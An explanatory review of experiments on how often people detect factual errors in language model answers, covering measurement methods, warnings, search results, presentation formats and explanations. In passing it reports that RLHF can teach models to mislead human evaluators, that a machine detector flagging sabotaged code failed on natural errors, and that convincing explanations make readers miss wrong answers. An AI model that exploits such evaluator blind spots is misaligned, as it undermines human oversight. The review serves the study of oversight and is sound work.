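# How often people detect factual errors in language model answers: the experimental evidence

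## How a detection rate is defined and measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that states something false or unsupported as fact. Because the answers read fluently whether or not they are true, the wording often gives no hint of an error, and a reader has to catch it from the content.

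Many safeguards assume that readers detect errors in model answers. Legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argued in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, come with the reassurance that a clinician signs every note. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method for chatbots, rewards a model for the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, so mistakes the raters overlook can shape the model.

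In experiments that test the assumption, participants read model answers, some of them wrong. The detection rate is the share of the wrong answers that participants judge wrong, reject or correct. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured a rate of about 25% for small fabrications in general-knowledge answers, while Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported results that amount to about 70% for faulty computer programs. It helps to know where the errors came from and what counted as catching one before comparing such rates.

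### Planted and natural errors

To plant an error, a researcher either edits a model's answer or instructs the model to get something wrong. Nahar and colleagues used instructions. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer 54 general questions correctly, then used a game-style prompt to obtain two false versions of each answer, one containing a subtle fabrication and the other a glaring one. In January 2024 they showed the results to 419 US participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each question appeared in all three versions across the sample, so a difference in detection between versions cannot come from the topic. The main advantage of planting errors is that the researcher knows where each one is and how serious it is.

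Researchers can also plant errors in a live conversation. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plausible misinformation into the replies of a GPT-4 chatbot while 77 people from two universities used it for three tasks. Liu and colleagues regard the method as a compromise between realism and reproducibility.

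Realistic errors are hard to plant. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about the materials for a test of AI skills. The model refused in all five runs, and some refusals included the reason, which revealed the planned error. Their software now inserts errors after the model has replied. It adds content that the source does not contain or leaves content out, both common errors in machine-written summaries.

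Planted errors can also be too hard. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to catch, and on average more severe, than a comparison set of bugs that the model had produced itself.

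That comparison set is also biased. It consists of natural errors, which a model makes without being asked to, but OpenAI knew of them only because an earlier rater had spotted them. A detection rate measured on such a sample will tend to overstate how well readers detect errors, because the sample excludes errors that everyone missed.

Wen and colleagues avoided this by using tasks with an independent answer key. Their models, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. Readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average. The researchers could therefore identify natural errors whether or not any participant had noticed them. However, they could not choose the errors, and the method works only for tasks for which someone can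 write an answer key.

Open-ended text has no such key, and even the number of errors is in dispute. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. They found 13,678 candidate errors, of which 618 findings remained after a filter for importance and a review by two AI models instructed to refute whatever they defensibly could. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. Any detection rate for clinicians reading those notes would also depend on that standard.

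Some evidence suggests that planted and natural errors differ in nature as well as in difficulty. Wen and colleagues tried a technique, based on a model's internal activity, that had been almost perfect at flagging the output of a model trained to write sabotaged code. It did little better than guessing on the natural errors of their own models. This result concerns a machine detector and applies to human readers only by analogy, but it is a reason to be wary of taking a detection rate for planted errors as a rate for natural ones.

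### Four outcomes, many names

When participants must judge each answer correct or wrong, calling a wrong answer wrong is a detection, and calling it correct is a miss. Calling a correct answer wrong is a false alarm, and calling it correct is a correct acceptance. The detection rate and the miss rate are percentages of the wrong answers, so they add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is a percentage of the correct answers and cannot be calculated from the other two rates.

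Published terms do not follow this scheme. Wen and colleagues report a "human false positive rate", which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, or the miss rate. A reader used to medical tests would take it for the false alarm rate. The researchers computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This makes the comparison between the two versions fair, but these questions may also be harder than average for people.

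A detection rate also depends on whether the experiment counts an unsure answer as a detection. Wen's evaluators gave their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25 points, and only values above 50% counted as approval, so an answer of 50% on a wrong output counted as a detection. Nahar's participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5, and only a 1 or a 2 counted as detecting a fabrication, so a 3 ("unsure") counted as a miss.

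Nahar and colleagues also put the chance level at 40%, because two of the five points on the scale count as a detection. A guesser who never used the midpoint would reach 50%. In their data, the average rating can give a different impression from the detection rate. Subtle fabrications had a mean rating of 3.21, close to the middle of the scale, which suggests indecision, yet only 28.6% of the judgements counted as detections.

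Another measure uses the number of approved answers as its denominator. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 high school graduates judge answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. They define "false trust" as the share of approved answers that are wrong, and "misjudgment", which is the miss rate, as the share of wrong answers that participants approve. Among participants who saw an answer without an explanation, false trust was 47.3% and misjudgment was 54.2%.

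Those figures are similar only because half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. The participants approved 60.4% of the correct answers. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and participants had approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates, misjudgment would have stayed at 54.2%, but false trust would have fallen to about 4.5%. False trust can therefore be low even when readers miss most of a model's errors, if the model rarely makes them.

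Many experiments record whether the participant's final answer agrees with the model's, without asking the participant to judge the model's answer. Researchers usually measure overreliance, the adoption of a model's wrong answer, this way. Agreement is an imperfect measure of missed errors, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the planted misinformation remained in the finished work. An error can remain because nobody noticed it, or because someone doubted it but used it anyway.

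Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that such measures combine: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect one's decision. Their review tabulates 18 studies. Nearly all measure the effect on decisions, but according to the table, only six examine checking and two examine suspicion. Only one study, a quiz with a chatbot assistant, has the two measures needed to distinguish readers who are good at spotting errors from those who are merely suspicious.

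### Sensitivity and response bias

A person who calls every answer wrong has a detection rate of 100% but is useless as a checker. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues proposed as a framework for human oversight, addresses this by separating sensitivity, which is how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, from response bias, which is the person's general tendency to call answers wrong.

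The theory supposes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reader objects whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who objects to right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The position of the threshold is

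c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

and with wrong answers as the thing to detect, a positive c means reluctance to object.

Take two invented readers who each check the same 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Correct answers flagged, of 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
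| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | −0.08 |

B tells right from wrong no better than A does, even though B's detection rate is much higher. B catches four more errors only by objecting more often, which also produces twelve more false alarms. A could match B's detection rate by becoming more suspicious, without learning anything. Peh and colleagues write that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", so they place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, and people who object indiscriminately lose marks.

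In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles in which they had to decide whether a theme was present. Some had help from pre-generated GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw a recommendation from the AI had a lower threshold for accepting a theme than those without AI, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34, though accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the designs. A "hit" in this experiment is spotting a theme that is there, so d′ measures skill at the puzzle rather than detection of AI errors.

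The sign of c also depends on what a study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting good advice as a hit, so a positive c there means a person tends to reject advice.

Small samples cause another problem. Each of Palod's participants saw four wrong answers, and someone who catches all four has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a detection to the count and one to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity over several tasks.

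### When errors are rare

Error prevalence is the share of all answers that are wrong. It affects how many of a reader's flags are justified, even if the reader's ability stays the same. In the invented example, prevalence was 20%, and 12 of A's 20 flags were justified. If only 2 answers in 100 were wrong and A's two rates stayed the same, A would on average catch 1.2 errors and raise 9.8 false alarms, so about nine flags in ten would be mistaken. For B, 94% of flags would be mistaken.

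The number of errors that get past a reader follows from a single multiplication:

surviving errors = error prevalence × miss rate

If 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, A lets through 8 of them (20% × 40%) and B lets through 4. If 2 are wrong, A lets through 0.8 and B 0.4, so B's extra suspicion catches only 0.4 more errors per 100 answers and raises about 15 more false alarms. These results are only as accurate as the error and miss rates used to calculate them. If clinicians missed 40% of faulty notes, the range of error rates that Fox and colleagues found would leave 11 to 39 undetected faulty notes in every 100.

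How suspicious a reader should be depends on how common errors are as well as on the stakes. Under the rule Peh and colleagues give for maximising expected value, a reader objects when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one. β is the ratio of correct to wrong answers, multiplied by the stakes in judging a correct answer and divided by the stakes in judging a wrong one. With equal stakes, β is 4 when 20 answers in 100 are wrong and 49 when 2 are. A reader with a d′ of 1.5 who followed the rule would detect about 43% of errors in the first case and about 3% in the second. That reader would detect 77% of the rarer errors only if the stakes were 49 times as high for a wrong answer as for a correct one. A low detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to a reliable model, even without any loss of attention when errors are rare.

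Most experiments use much higher error rates. Half of the answers in the Palod experiment were wrong, as were two thirds of those that Nahar's participants read. Palod and colleagues chose half because, if the model is nearly always right, people who trust everything do well and every condition looks equally good. A high rate is also more practical, since at a prevalence of 2% a participant would have to read 200 answers to see four errors. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment with GPT-4o answers that aimed for 600 participants, notes that they probably saw more unreliable answers than they would in real use.

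### Difficulty, instructions and sources

The difficulty of the errors is one of three features of a test that shift the detection rate before a researcher varies anything else. In one of Nahar's items, the correct answer gave a colour as white. The subtle fabrication changed it to a pale violet hue, while the glaring one changed it to neon green and added a claim about a secret kept by the world's space agencies. Across all items, participants detected 28.6% of the subtle fabrications and 52.9% of the glaring ones, so a researcher could have moved the overall rate by about 24 points by changing the mix.

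Difficulty also depends on the reader. Among participants in the Palod experiment who saw only the answer, those who had said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, counting right and wrong answers together. Those who could not solve the problem, or would have needed more time, judged about 47% correctly.

Instructions matter because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, people busy with a task seldom consider whether a statement is true unless prompted. Nahar and colleagues showed half of their participants a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. Detection rose from 25% to 32% for subtle fabrications and from 48% to 57% for glaring ones. Ratings of the correct answers hardly changed, which suggests that the warning did not simply make participants more suspicious of every answer. But both groups had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which is itself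 an instruction to look for errors. Somebody using a chatbot to plan a trip is not asked to do this. Warnings also do not always help. In a study of medical students that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily the students took its diagnostic advice.

How to interpret a missed error also depends on what participants can check the answer against. Palod and colleagues chose problems beyond their participants' training and designed the experiment assuming they would not consult outside tools, so a miss there mostly means that a wrong answer looked plausible. In the three tasks that Liu and colleagues set, participants could judge the chatbot's replies by their own knowledge in a quiz, by a given text when summarising an article, and by searching the web when planning a trip. When participants have a source, a miss can also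 mean that they did not open it.

People can also miss errors when they check an answer. Wen's evaluators could run the programs they were judging and write their own tests, but some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

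## Ordinary readers judging single answers

In the simplest experiments on error detection, people without special training read a few short answers and judge how accurate or credible each one is. They did not ask the questions themselves, and most can use only the text and what they already know. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced the models, so the detection rates apply to answers from that period. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between readers with and without a warning, depend less on the model.

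### Warnings and the size of the error

Nahar and colleagues gave each participant 18 answers: six correct, six with a subtle fabrication and six with a glaring one. One question was how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time. The correct answer put him at 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The subtle version made him 5 feet 4 inches and notably short, and the glaring version made him 7 feet 2 inches. Half of the participants saw the warning with every answer.

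| | Correct answers | Subtle fabrications | Glaring fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (1–5), no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Mean rating (1–5), warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Called inaccurate, no warning | 8.6% | 25.3% | 48.4% |
| Called inaccurate, warning | 8.0% | 31.8% | 57.4% |
| Unsure, no warning | 18.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| Unsure, warning | 19.9% | 22.5% | 19.9% |

The false alarm rate stayed at about 8%, so the warning did not simply make participants more suspicious of every answer. The value of d′, calculated from the pooled percentages, rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for subtle fabrications and from 1.32 to 1.59 for glaring ones.

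Part of the gain, however, comes from counting "unsure" as a miss. When the warning moved a participant from "unsure" to "somewhat inaccurate", that counted as a new detection, even though the participant would not have believed the answer without the warning either. Counting "unsure" as an objection roughly halves the gain, with d′ rising from 0.60 to 0.69 for subtle fabrications and from 1.20 to 1.33 for glaring ones.

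The size of the error mattered more than the warning. It made a difference of 23 percentage points among participants without a warning, while the warning added 6 to 9 points. When asked afterwards why they had judged answers false, 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% mentioned logical errors, and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. An answer that understates Napoleon's height by two and a half inches is neither illogical nor absurd, so a reader has to know his height to notice the error.

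Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, measured higher detection rates for medical advice. In August 2025 they showed 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. They had asked Genspark, an AI service, to write the exchanges and make some of the answers inaccurate. Participants judged whether each answer was accurate. Between 42% and 77% of them disagreed with each of the five inaccurate answers, for an average detection rate of 58%. The average false alarm rate on the ten accurate answers was 14%. Neither age nor confidence in understanding health information was significantly associated with trust in the advice.

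Seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer, but the disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. This is only weak evidence that disclaimers fail, because their wording differed between answers and the design did not vary them independently of accuracy and tone. Denecke and Gabarron also classified the answers as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician, and did not randomise the order. Nahar's experiment randomised the warning, so it provides better evidence of what a warning does, at least for general knowledge.

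### Paying for a fact-check

Buchanan and Hickman (2023), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, registered an experiment in which participants' pay depended on their judgments, unlike in a simple rating task. They planned to recruit 450 people, each of whom would read text by either a human or ChatGPT and choose to trust it, not to trust it, or to buy a fact-check. The experiment ran from June to August 2023. According to *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023), a post about the results on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, participants earned a bonus for correctly identifying whether a paragraph contained errors. Those who bought the fact-check received a smaller, guaranteed bonus.

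A participant who wants to maximise expected earnings should buy the fact-check whenever their confidence in their own verdict is lower than the certain bonus divided by the full bonus. If the certain bonus were three quarters of the full one, they should buy the check if they were 70% sure but not if they were 80% sure. Buying a check therefore indicates that a participant doubts their verdict, not necessarily that they have found an error. It can also indicate a dislike of risk, but random assignment should spread that evenly across the groups.

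Buchanan and Hickman told some participants whether a human or ChatGPT had written the text and asked the others to guess. Those who guessed trusted text more when they believed a human had written it. Those who were told were equally sceptical of humans and ChatGPT, and they bought more fact-checks overall. According to *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE*, a later Economist Writing Every Day post about the published paper, they were also less likely to trust their own judgement of the paragraph's accuracy.

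The authorship label raised doubt about human and AI text alike, whereas Nahar's warning made participants more critical of false answers only. In the blog posts, Buchanan treats the extra fact-checking as a benefit, and it does protect readers who would otherwise have trusted a false paragraph. But a label that names the author gives readers little help in choosing which paragraphs to check.

### Search results beside the answer

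*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search helps readers judge answers, with 560 US participants from Prolific. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1 wrote the answers in August 2024, again in correct, subtly false and glaringly false versions. Each participant rated nine answers, three of each kind. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves, with the query already typed in, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

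| Mean accuracy rating (1–5) | Correct answers | Subtle fabrications | Glaring fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results, whether supplied or found by participants, lowered the ratings of false answers but not those of correct ones. The gap in ratings between correct answers and subtle fabrications widened from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and to 0.74 when participants searched for themselves. Participants who did their own searches also rated correct answers higher than the other two groups did. The results they found were no better than the supplied ones, so Nahar and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people discount evidence in favour of an AI's answer when the AI system seems to have supplied it.

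Even so, both groups with search results rated subtle fabrications above 3 on average, on the "accurate" side of the scale. For nine questions in ten, at least one search result contained the correct answer, so many participants must have overlooked the contradiction or judged it too small to matter. The paper reports average ratings but no detection rates, so it is unclear how many.

Some participants who had to search may not have done so properly. Only 67% of the uploaded screenshots were usable, and the main analysis included people who uploaded the wrong image or a broken file. Actually searching may therefore have a larger effect than the table shows. Just over half of the search results also included an AI-generated response, so participants were often comparing one AI answer with another.

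The experiment cannot show how much misleading search results would harm detection, because about 9% of the results contained a wrong answer and the researchers did not vary the quality of the results. Research on news suggests that misleading results could do harm. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reviews studies in which searching online to verify a false story increased belief in it, mainly because people relied on poor sources. Queries that reused the story's own wording tended to bring up worse results. Participants in the search experiment mostly avoided this risk because they left 97% of the pre-typed queries unchanged. Someone who pastes a sentence from a chatbot's wrong answer into a search engine might get worse results.

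### The same errors in a conversation or an article

Presentation also affects how credible an error looks. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) used short texts on topics such as appendicitis, the Titanic and Slovenia, based on Wikipedia and other reliable sources. They planted two to four errors in half of the texts each participant saw. Some errors required no knowledge to detect, such as advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that the wolf would not notice you.

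Anderl and colleagues ran an experiment twice in 2023 with UK participants from Prolific, first with 556 people and then with 666. Participants saw the texts as a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing its reply, or a video of the voice assistant Alexa speaking. They rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was. In the second experiment, half the participants saw versions without brand names.

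In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when Alexa read them aloud than when they appeared as an encyclopedia page. Participants also did worse with the ChatGPT format than with the encyclopedia page in the second experiment, but the difference in the first was not statistically significant. The evidence that listening makes errors harder to notice is therefore stronger than the evidence that a chat window does. Removing the brand names made no difference, so the effects do not seem to depend on the reputation of ChatGPT or Wikipedia.

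Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they rated the same text as more credible when it seemed to come from a chatbot or voice assistant. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes evidently did not make participants more critical of a particular answer.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a clearer difference between the chat and article formats. Their 405 participants, 80% women and many of them students, read four health texts in Polish. Two were false. One promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. These claims came from a fact-checking service, not from a model's errors. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the false texts at 2.17 when they looked like an online article and at 2.56 when they looked like a ChatGPT conversation.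 Ratings of the true texts hardly differed, at 3.17 and 3.09.

A third group saw the texts as posts in a discussion forum and rated the false ones higher still, at 2.83. A format can therefore make false claims more credible even without an AI's name attached. But the formats differed in more than conversational style. For instance, the article had a photograph, and the forum showed a username that suggested health expertise. The analysis also excluded 49 people who could not correctly say afterwards which format they had seen, so the result applies to readers who noticed the format. Frequent users of language models were neither more nor less inclined to believe the ChatGPT version.

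### Why one experiment found 84%

Participants did far better in an experiment with 27 people, most of them students, reported in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They judged whether sentences matched photographs while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). On average they judged 101 of 120 sentences correctly, or 84%.

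The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can interpret images, describe a large set of photographs, then selected 60 descriptions in which it had made a mistake. From each they took one clearly false sentence and one true one. Participants looked at the photograph for six seconds, then read the sentence one word at a time and answered yes or no. They recognised 91% of relation errors, which misstate how things in the picture relate to each other, 89% of entity errors, which name something that is not there, and 86% of attribute errors, which give a wrong number, state or action. These differences were not statistically significant.

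The overall figure of 84% includes true sentences that participants accepted, so it is not a detection rate. All three rates for false sentences are above 84%, which implies that participants were less accurate on the true ones. The averages are consistent with a detection rate of about 88% and a false alarm rate of about 20%, more than twice the false alarm rate in Nahar's warning experiment. Zhu's participants were better than Nahar's at telling true sentences from false ones, but they were also more willing to call a sentence false.

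Differences in scoring explain much of the contrast with the 25% that Nahar and colleagues measured for subtle fabrications. Zhu's participants could not answer "unsure", and half of the sentences they read were true. Nahar's results become more comparable if half of the "unsure" responses count as right and correct and false answers get equal weight. Participants without a warning would then have judged about 60% of answers correctly when the fabrications were subtle and 71% when they were glaring. This leaves a difference of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points between the two studies.

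Item difficulty probably accounts for much of the rest. Zhu and colleagues chose a task that needs almost no prior knowledge, and participants had seen the evidence only seconds before. Nahar's questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection based on common misconceptions, and participants had to rely largely on memory. Some fabrications, such as the subtle one about Napoleon's height, agreed with a popular belief, so a reader's background knowledge can make the false answer look more plausible than the true one.

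Zhu's instructions were also more specific. Participants in both experiments had to judge every item, but Zhu's had practised beforehand and knew before each photograph appeared that they would have to compare a sentence with it. Nahar's participants had to decide for themselves which details of an answer to doubt. Zhu's participants also read only one sentence per item, at a fixed pace of three quarters of a second per word, so they could not skim. Nahar's answers ran to two or three sentences, and one altered detail could appear among several true ones. No experiment here varied these features separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributes.

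When participants caught an error, their EEG responses to the false word differed from those to true words, starting within about a tenth of a second. When they missed the error, the researchers found no significant difference. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell false words from true ones using the EEG recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.94 for errors that participants had caught, and between 0.49 and 0.53 for errors they had missed.

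This fits the idea that participants usually failed to notice the errors they missed, rather than noticing them and letting them pass. However, at a detection rate of 88%, each participant missed only about seven false sentences, which is too few to rule out a weak response to the missed errors.

### From rating an answer to using one

These designs are good for identifying what makes errors easier to notice. The experiments by Nahar and Anderl randomly assigned which participants saw a warning, a search result or a chat window, so differences between groups reflect those features and not the type of reader. But all participants had to judge every answer, so the resulting rates don't measure how often people look for errors without being asked.

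Nahar and colleagues came closest to observing unprompted reactions by letting participants like, dislike or share each answer before rating it. The warning led participants to dislike more of the false answers, but it did not significantly reduce liking or sharing. They liked 49% of the subtle fabrications with the warning and 55% without it, and shared about 12% in both cases. A warning that improves accuracy ratings may therefore do less to stop people from sharing errors.

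The experiments also control how much people check. Anderl and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had looked anything up online. As planned in advance, the researchers excluded the roughly 7% in each experiment who said they had, so the published ratings come only from people who did not check. In the search experiment, one group had to search for every answer, whether or not they doubted it. Ordinary use differs from both arrangements because people choose which answers to check.

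Participants probably read more attentively than they would at home. In Nahar's warning experiment, they spent about 13 minutes on 18 answers, or 43 seconds on each, and the researchers expected people who come across false content on social media to do worse. People who ask a chatbot their own question may care more about the answer than paid participants do. They may also know less about the subject, which is often why they asked. But they can ask the chatbot a follow-up question or find out that its advice does not work, which participants in these experiments could not do.

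## What happens when a wrong answer comes with an explanation

Most chatbot answers include supporting text, such as details that back up a fact or the steps of a calculation. Researchers call this text an explanation, even when it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

An explanation could make a wrong answer easier to detect, because it may contain a false fact or a faulty step that a reader notices. But it also makes the answer look better supported, which may be enough to convince a reader who cannot check the details. If explanations only persuade, people accept more right and wrong answers alike, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate both fall. If explanations expose errors, people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

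### Explanations compared with source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people from Prolific to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose contributors based them on Wikipedia and tried to fool other people with them.

Sixteen participants saw only the claims. The others, in groups of 16, also saw one of four aids:

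- ten passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia
- an explanation by GPT-3.5, which included its verdict on the claim
- both the passages and the explanation
- two texts by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false

GPT-3.5 based its texts on the same ten passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

Participants judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Checking a claim took them about one minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages. The results look much less favourable to explanations when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

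| Claims judged correctly | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Only participants who received the ordinary explanation saw the model's verdict, so only the 35% and 43% are detection rates. The other figures in that column are accuracy rates for people who judged the same claims without seeing the verdict. Readers of the explanation missed 65% of the model's errors, but people who saw only the claim got 51% of these claims wrong, so the verdict and explanation together account for about 14 points of the miss rate.

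Participants spent about as long on claims with a wrong explanation as on those with a right one. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. They wrote this even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

Giving people the passages along with the explanation did not significantly improve detection. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages, but they detected 43% of the errors. People given only the passages judged 54% of the same claims correctly, though with 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

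Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when the model's verdict was right and lowered it by 19 when the verdict was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, explanations would give better overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27). With a very reliable model, people could therefore make fewer mistakes overall with explanations than with passages, but miss more of the model's errors.

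No group in this experiment saw the verdict without an explanation. Participants may have followed the verdict itself, whatever text came with it.

### Adding reasons to a bare answer

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 US adults from Prolific answer eight factual questions in August 2024 with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, one per question, in a random order.

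Kim and colleagues planted the wrong answers. For each question, they used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to generate one explanation of why the right answer was correct and another of why the wrong answer was correct. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves. They received no feedback and did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so participants detected an error by choosing the one Theta had not given.

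| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| False alarm rate | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

The d′ values here are calculated from the pooled percentages. Adding an explanation lowered both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, as one would expect if explanations mainly persuade people that the answer is right. The evidence that explanations make people agree more in general is stronger than the evidence that they make people detect fewer errors. If the responses are treated as independent, the 4.6-point drop in the detection rate is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance.

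The negative values of d′ mean that participants rejected Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones. This follows from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions based on children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One asked whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water (lungs do). Guessing would get 50% right, so people's intuitions about these questions tended to be wrong, and Theta's errors often agreed with what participants already believed.

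Even someone who ignored Theta would probably have answered most of these questions incorrectly, so the detection rates of 17% to 32% are a poor guide to how people would do on ordinary questions. Comparisons between the columns are more informative, because random assignment spread the questions across all kinds of response.

Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation. A follow-up question might reveal an error in a real conversation, but encouraging such questions rarely helped in a preliminary study of 16 people using ChatGPT. Participants repeated their tasks with suggestions such as asking the chatbot why it might be wrong, and they gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

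That preliminary study also provides a small sample of natural errors. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants' final answers agreed with it in nine, a detection rate of 31%. Participants were mostly confident in these wrong answers, averaging 6.15 on a seven-point scale. According to Palod and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people overestimated the accuracy of model answers that came with the models' default explanations.

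### Links that most people left unopened

Sources had a different effect from explanations. Adding links to a bare answer raised detection by 10 points and lowered false alarms by 6, so participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also spent longer on the questions, especially when Theta was wrong (an average of 1.39 minutes, compared with 0.89 without links).

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one every time they could, and the rest did so for some questions. When Theta was wrong, participants chose the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Participants decided for themselves whether to click, so this difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

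Opening links may not explain the whole benefit. Participants who left them unopened also did slightly better than participants without links, who detected 19.5% of Theta's errors, though that gap could be due to chance. Of those who opened a link, 63% still ended up with the wrong answer. Poor links don't explain this, because Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and judged them all to be real, relevant and generally accurate. Links from a chatbot that cites missing or irrelevant pages would presumably help less, and might make a wrong answer more convincing.

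People can also fail to correct a wrong answer after a longer search. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

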